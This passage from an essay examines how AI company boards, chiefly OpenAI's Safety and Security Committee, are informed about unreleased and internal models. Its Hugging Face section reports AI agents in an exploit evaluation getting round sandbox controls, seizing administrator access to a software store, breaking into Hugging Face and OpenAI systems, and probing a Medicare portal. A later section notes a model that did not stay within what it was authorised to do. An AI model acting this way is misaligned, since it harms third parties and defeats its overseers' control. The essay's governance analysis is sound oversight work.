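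Internal use also makes it harder to know when to report. A public release has a date, but Kwon and Casper describe internal systems that companies can adjust continuously and connect to other software without announcing a new version. Companies also often use "helpful-only" versions internally, which comply with any request, much like the first GPT-4 Labenz tested. A director who asked about new models could truthfully be told there were none, even if engineers had let an existing model change the company's code a week earlier.

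Directors would therefore do better to ask how the company uses its models. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, list questions that would suit a board, although they mainly had the public and regulators in mind. They want companies to state which tasks their internal models perform, how long the models work without a person steering them, who has access, and what share of changes to the system for training new models is reviewed by a human expert. The questions also cover publicly available models that the company relies on for important work such as AI research.

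To protect commercial secrets, they propose publishing only summaries and giving the details to regulators and other trusted parties. A company willing to do that could hardly claim that its own directors were less trustworthy. They also suggest reporting test scores at each major internal update or every 90 days, whichever comes first. With a fixed deadline, directors would notice a missing report and could draw the same conclusion as the apple buyers. A model could do a lot of work in 90 days, so a change in what it is allowed to do should be reported without waiting for the end of the quarter.

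### How well the models fit 2023

Economic theory explains the test in India best, because the directors had no reason to think Altman had anything to mention. But investors in Dye's model at least know what kind of news a manager might be hiding, and can allow for it. OpenAI's directors were worse off, because they had probably never considered that Microsoft might test GPT-4 on the public without approval, and so would have learned nothing from Altman's silence.

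The launch of ChatGPT fits these models less well, because the managers in them withhold bad news, whereas Altman says OpenAI expected the launch to be a minor event. If he forgot to mention it to the board, a checklist would have fixed the problem.

The economists also don't account for lying. That is reasonable for apples, but Altman's critics accuse him of making false statements about safety reviews as well as leaving things out. A false statement can do more damage than silence. Directors who hear nothing about a review may ask about it, but they will probably move on if they hear that the model has passed. A dated list of decisions makes false statements easier to catch, and an executive who expects the directors to check has less reason to make one.

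Investors who distrust a silent manager can pay a little less for the shares, which affects the manager at once. OpenAI's directors also lacked this option, because the nonprofit had no share price. Short of dismissing Altman, they would have had to order regular reports, hire their own adviser or limit what he could approve alone.

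## How boards have been informed since 2023

When Altman regained his board seat in March 2024, three new outside directors joined Bret Taylor, Larry Summers and Adam D'Angelo on the board: Sue Desmond-Hellmann, who had run the Gates Foundation; Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony; and Fidji Simo, then chief executive of the grocery delivery company Instacart. OpenAI again had six outside directors, as many as when ChatGPT came out, and Altman was the only inside director.

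This formally gave the outside directors much more power, since they could again remove the chief executive without an insider's vote. But Sutskever was no longer on the board, so the only director who saw OpenAI from the inside was the chief executive they were supposed to oversee.

### The Safety and Security Committee

On 28 May 2024, the day the podcast with Toner's interview came out, OpenAI announced a new board committee, the Safety and Security Committee. Its members included Altman, Taylor, D'Angelo and Seligman (Fortune, 2024). The committee had 90 days to review the company's safety processes and was to make recommendations to the full board. Altman would have helped to write the recommendations and then sat on the board that received them.

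This arrangement lasted less than four months. In August, OpenAI (2024) appointed Zico Kolter to the board and the committee. He heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University and studies how to make AI models robust against attack, so the board had a director who could read a technical evaluation as a specialist for the first time since Sutskever left. In September, OpenAI made the committee independent and Altman left it. Kolter became chair, and the other members were D'Angelo, Seligman and Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general.

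OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) also said that company leaders would brief the committee on safety evaluations for "major model releases". The committee would receive regular reports on technical assessments of current and future models and on monitoring after release, and would have regular contact with representatives of the safety and security teams. With the full board, it could delay a launch until the company had dealt with safety concerns.

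This is an improvement on 2022 and 2023. An executive who launched a major model without briefing the committee would now be breaking a published commitment, and no such rule is known from when ChatGPT launched. The committee also receives evaluation results, whereas the old board was told that the Deployment Safety Board (DSB) had given its approval. The committee had already reviewed the results for o1, the reasoning model that probably grew out of Q*, when OpenAI announced the changes.

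However, the company's leaders still brief the committee, and OpenAI did not define a "major" release, so ChatGPT might not have counted as one. Contact with safety staff gives directors a second source, but OpenAI did not explain who picks the representatives or whether directors can talk to them without an executive present.

In a document for the Paris AI summit in February 2025, OpenAI (2025) again described the committee's work as oversight of major releases. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leaders accept or reject the recommendations, and the committee oversees those decisions. The committee therefore normally considers a choice that management has already made. Receiving the group's original advice, including advice that leaders rejected, would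 protect the directors best, but the framework's description of their role does not guarantee this.

Kolter told AP in November 2025 that the committee could ask for a release to be delayed, but he would not say whether it had ever stopped one, because its proceedings are confidential. Confidentiality is reasonable for a committee that discusses security flaws, but it means outsiders can't tell whether the committee regularly makes demands or has never objected.

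### The terms of October 2025

In October 2025, OpenAI turned its capped-profit company into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of it. Kathy Jennings and Rob Bonta, the attorneys general of Delaware and California, agreed not to oppose the change if OpenAI met certain conditions, many of which concern the Safety and Security Committee (SSC).

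According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the committee stays with the nonprofit and can require changes or halt a release, even if the model meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds. If it could only enforce those thresholds, it would depend on whoever set them. On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' interests. The committee's chair must sit on the nonprofit's board but not the company's, and within a year the nonprofit must have at least one more director who is not on the company's board.

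The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed, goes further in some places. The company and the nonprofit must make a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's safety and security actions, in line with earlier practice. Kolter may attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees, and he receives everything the board regularly gets, plus anything else it gets about AI safety and security.

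Under these terms, Kolter should always know at least as much about safety as the company's directors do, but he might not know more. If management tells the company's board nothing about a model, this clause entitles him to nothing. With the same right in early 2023, Toner would have been entitled to Altman's inaccurate report that the DSB had approved three enhancements to GPT-4.

Another clause might have helped her more. It requires the company to give the nonprofit, free of charge, the access it reasonably needs to advanced research, models and employees. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides. The clause seems to go beyond a director's legal right to inspect records, since a director with the board's support could ask to try an unreleased model or interview the engineer who tested it. But the attorneys general wrote it to support the nonprofit's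 work in general, and OpenAI may impose conditions to protect its intellectual property. It isn't known whether any director has used the clause to test a model.

Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory" because there was no evidence of it ever imposing its values on the company. The dismissal of Altman could be a counterexample, though it lasted only five days and hardly refutes him. Weissman doubts that directors are willing to use their power, but even willing directors need to know when to use it.

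The attorneys general also depend on OpenAI for information. Under the memorandum, senior people from the company meet Bonta's office every quarter, and members of the nonprofit's Mission & Strategy Committee are available twice a year. The memorandum does not provide for such meetings with the SSC, which would know more about unreleased models. Bonta said he was relying on information that OpenAI had given him and asserted was accurate. He may hire experts at the nonprofit's expense, but only to review major transactions.

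### Whether the committee covers internal models

The terms give the committee authority over safety practices in "model development and deployment", which is broad enough to cover a model that only OpenAI's employees use. When the OpenAI Foundation appointed a new director in September 2026, it described the committee's remit as "across all of OpenAI". But the only thing the terms explicitly let the committee halt is a release. Its right to approve safety actions presumably also lets it object to internal deployment or a training run, though nobody appears to have tested this in public.

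The committee's information about internal models is a bigger problem, because its briefings are tied to releases. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets Californian and European AI law. It applies to models OpenAI has released and "in some cases" to internal ones, for risks that arise when a model gets round oversight. Under the framework, the SSC sees material changes to the document itself. The published procedure for safety incidents has staff assess severity and notify "appropriate internal teams", but does not mention the board.

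Under the same framework, the directors of OpenAI Ireland Limited, a subsidiary, oversee the most serious risks for the purposes of EU law. This separate board is presumably even further from the researchers in California than the SSC is.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 happened during ExploitGym, an evaluation that tests whether a model can find and use security flaws. The two models involved were the public GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, and most of the activity came from the prototype. A committee that heard only about major releases would not have heard about the prototype.

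OpenAI published a technical report in August that lets readers work out who in the company knew what. Artifactory, which appears throughout the report, is the software store that gave the agents approved programs without giving them open access to the internet.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people at OpenAI knew |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 26 May | Used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet | An internal team saw agents using a message board and getting online without permission |
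| 27 June | Scanned the research network | Responders traced it to ExploitGym; on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not have to stop |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded Artifactory after taking administrator control of it | Responders found the compromise and took the system offline |
| 7–8 July | Got back online within about a day of the restart | OpenAI had restarted cyber evaluations on 7 July after making repairs |
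| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI had not yet detected the intrusion |
| 19–20 July | Attacked OpenAI's own infrastructure | An alert led staff to stop the evaluation and connect it with Hugging Face |

According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand the significance of the message board in early July. The company conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that the first of these came almost seven weeks before the break-in.

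In 2023, outside directors complained that the chief executive did not tell them things he knew. Here there is no evidence that an executive hid anything, because the warnings seem to have stopped before they reached one. Even a candid chief executive can't brief the committee on an alert that an on-call engineer closed without reporting. For the same reason, the chair's right to receive whatever the company's board receives would not have helped.

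The committee heard about the attack fairly quickly once management understood it. OpenAI connected its agents with the break-in on 20 July. In a post dated 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said that it was "regularly briefing" the committee on the new controls and that the committee was overseeing the review. OpenAI has since added to the post, so those words may not all date from 21 July. It isn't clear exactly when the first briefing took place, or whether anyone had told the committee about the events of May, June or early July.

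Reports would have had to be much more frequent to help. Agents wrote their first known stray file to Artifactory on 20 April and finished with Hugging Face on 13 July, 84 days later. The whole sequence could have fallen between two quarterly reports, or between two reports made 90 days apart, the interval Charnock and colleagues suggest for internal models.

Even a director who asked in June whether OpenAI monitored its internal models could have been misled by an honest "yes." OpenAI already monitored its internal deployments and its largest training runs, but its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledged that the company had not monitored every run in which models used tools. To find the gap, the director would have had to ask which runs the company didn't monitor.

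OpenAI has since tightened its procedures. Its new system is supposed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. For the most serious alerts, it pages the safety, security and research teams, who must pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The company is also writing rules on which behaviour staff must escalate and who may stop a run. Directors could not usefully take part in a decision made in half an hour, but they could receive a list of the most serious alerts and their outcomes. The published outline of the rules does not require anyone to tell the committee about an incident.

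### Other pauses in 2026

OpenAI published *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) on 20 July 2026, the day it connected its agents with Hugging Face. It describes failures that staff saw during limited internal use of a model built for long tasks, which tests before deployment had not caught. OpenAI suspended access, wrote new tests, added monitoring of the model's full sequence of actions and then let some staff use it again. The company presented these as its own decisions, and there seems to be no public record of when the committee learned of the failures or whether it approved the model's return.

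OpenAI's staff deserve credit for noticing the failures and stopping. The episode also shows that a committee can learn only a little about a model's behaviour from evaluations alone. The briefing that OpenAI promised in 2024 covers safety evaluations, but the evaluations had missed these failures. To learn of them, directors would have needed reports on how the model behaved in use.

In August, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and held back its largest planned run for longer, partly because of Hugging Face and partly because its upcoming model, Astra, seemed able to carry out serious cyberattacks. It restarted the large run on 28 August. Four days later, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was the first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its framework, which requires safeguards during development as well as before release.

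These were among the most important safety decisions OpenAI had announced, but its August and September posts about them do not mention the board or the committee. The committee may have approved every step, but if so, OpenAI missed an easy chance to show that its oversight covers training as well as releases. The committee's role was least clear in the restart, because nobody was about to release the result.

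There is slightly better evidence for the release of Astra. Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*, a Ukrainian article based on TechCrunch reporting, writes that the committee has the final say on whether OpenAI releases such models. The article adds that Kolter had not commented publicly on the recent security incidents, and that OpenAI had not answered TechCrunch's question about his view of them.

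Also in August, OpenAI learned that its agents had accessed a portal for Medicare, the US public health insurance programme mainly for people over 65. AP reported in September that OpenAI had disclosed its agents' probing of government websites and had paused training of its latest models. The date the committee heard about the portal does not seem to be public, and the committee's role in the pause is unclear. The directors may have known weeks before the public, as with the 2023 hack, or may have found out at about the same time.

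At the end of September, Reuters relayed a report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do. The committee has the power to hold back a release, but it isn't publicly known whether it did so here. Management may have withdrawn the model before the committee considered it. Executives may have done so because they expected a refusal, in which case the committee would have influenced the decision without acting.

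OpenAI may still use a model internally after shelving its release. GPT-6.1 Astra would then be an unreleased model with no launch date, the kind the committee's briefings cover least well. If OpenAI decides to use it for its own research, the committee should receive the test results that prevented its release and a list of what staff are allowed to do with it.

### A director who can judge the evidence

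In September 2026, Paul Christiano joined the nonprofit's board and the SSC, and became a non-voting observer on the company's board. He led OpenAI's research on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend) from 2017 to 2021, then founded the Alignment Research Center, which tested early versions of GPT-4. He and Kolter are the two committee members who could read a log of an agent's actions and judge for themselves whether it was alarming. In 2023, the outside directors had only Sutskever to do this.

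Christiano is also unlikely to trust the company too readily. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He asked outsiders to judge companies by "externally verifiable behavior and results" and said that joining the board did not mean he endorsed OpenAI's safety practices.

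Because of his expertise, the committee depends much less on OpenAI's staff to interpret evidence, but he still needs them to supply it. He is also part-time and kept his job as an adviser at the US government's centre for testing AI models, where he will stay out of all model evaluations and anything concerning OpenAI.

### Anthropic's trust and risk reports

In September 2023, two months before OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, Anthropic announced a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. The trust holds a special class of shares that lets it choose and remove some of Anthropic's directors, and over time a majority. Paul Christiano was one of the first trustees.

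The trust limits the power of executives and investors to choose the people who oversee them. That would have been useful at OpenAI in 2023, when the board left three seats empty. But trustees are one step further from the models than directors are, so the trust does little by itself to inform the board about them. A large enough majority of shareholders can also change the trust's terms without the trustees' consent.

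Anthropic's safety policy does more to keep the board informed. Under the October 2024 version, if the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decided to deploy a model after a full assessment, they first had to send the board and the trust their decision, the underlying report, and internal and external feedback. This is better than a briefing because directors can read the objections as well as the conclusion. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and now relies partly on regular risk reports.

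Outside experts and a company's own staff can point out errors in a published risk report, which helps directors in a way that a confidential report can't. If Altman had put his statement about the three GPT-4 enhancements in a document that the DSB's members could read, somebody would probably have corrected it. In 2025 Anthropic published a trial report on whether its models might sabotage the company's work, and METR and a separate team inside Anthropic both reviewed it. However, Anthropic's employees still write the first draft and choose the evidence the reviewers start with.

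### Auditors inside the company

Directors would no longer have to wait for somebody to speak up if they had the internal audit team that Schuett proposes. The auditors could pick 20 closed incidents at random and check whether staff were right to close them, or compare a list of the company's models with the list of reviews.

OpenAI has some of the structure for this. Under the California memorandum, the company's board has an Audit & Risk Committee made up entirely of independent directors, and Kolter may attend its meetings. Such committees usually oversee financial audits, and it isn't clear that this one has auditors who examine models.

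Comparing lists could have exposed the unapproved test in India, even months later. A review of closed incidents should catch a decision like the one of 27 June 2026, but auditors rarely work fast enough to have done so before the agents broke into Hugging Face two weeks later. Auditors would have been more useful in showing that staff had repeatedly treated the agents' behaviour as a nuisance. Because the auditors would still be on the company's payroll, the committee rather than the chief executive should decide their pay and whether to dismiss them.

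### Evaluators from outside

OpenAI asked Redwood Research, another outside organisation, to join METR in examining the attack. The two organisations wrote a 91-page analysis in a few weeks, and OpenAI drew on their work in its own report. But Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) noted that OpenAI had asked them to cover only 7 to 13 July.

That week includes the break-in, so it was a sensible choice for studying how the agents had cooperated. For a director, the earlier weeks matter at least as much. The review covered events only from the day OpenAI restarted its cyber evaluations, so it left out the internet access that an internal team saw in May, the decision not to stop in June and the discovery on 5 July that agents had taken over Artifactory. The reviewers reached their own conclusions, but on a question OpenAI had chosen, and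 directors had to rely on the company's own account of the earlier events.

Embedded evaluators, who work inside a company with continuing access to its systems, might avoid this. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed his company to admitting them, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. An evaluator who was already there in May could have seen the message board without waiting for an invitation. Directors would then rely less on management to give them the facts and to decide when somebody should look.

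It depends on the terms, though. The company still decides whether to let the evaluators in and can ask them to leave. The evaluators also need employees who will talk to them freely, which the dismissals of October 2026 may have made less likely. In their letter to the SSC, the dismissed researchers were still asking for outside auditors, so they evidently thought OpenAI had not yet kept its promise.

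An evaluator who reports only to the executives is no use to the directors. Evaluators should be able to call Kolter directly, and the committee should be told if the company narrows their access. Without these rules, a company could let evaluators in, publish their favourable findings and leave its board to learn the rest from the news.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed an accord on advanced AI. According to AP, it is voluntary. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee.

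If a company's board has no AI safety committee, this could be a big change, because at least some directors would have a clear duty to ask about unreleased models. OpenAI already has the committee, so the auditor would be the more useful part. With an outside auditor, the board doesn't have to take management's word that a control works, as long as the auditor can test the control and not just read a description of it. The auditor won't help with a model that the company leaves off the audit list.

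American law dealt with a similar problem in financial reporting after the accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. Since 2002, a listed company's audit committee, rather than its management, has had to hire and supervise the outside accountants, who report directly to the committee. Nobody can force a company that signed the accord to do the same for its AI auditor. If the chief executive hires the auditor and can replace it, the auditor has a reason to keep the chief executive happy, and management will still partly decide what the directors hear.
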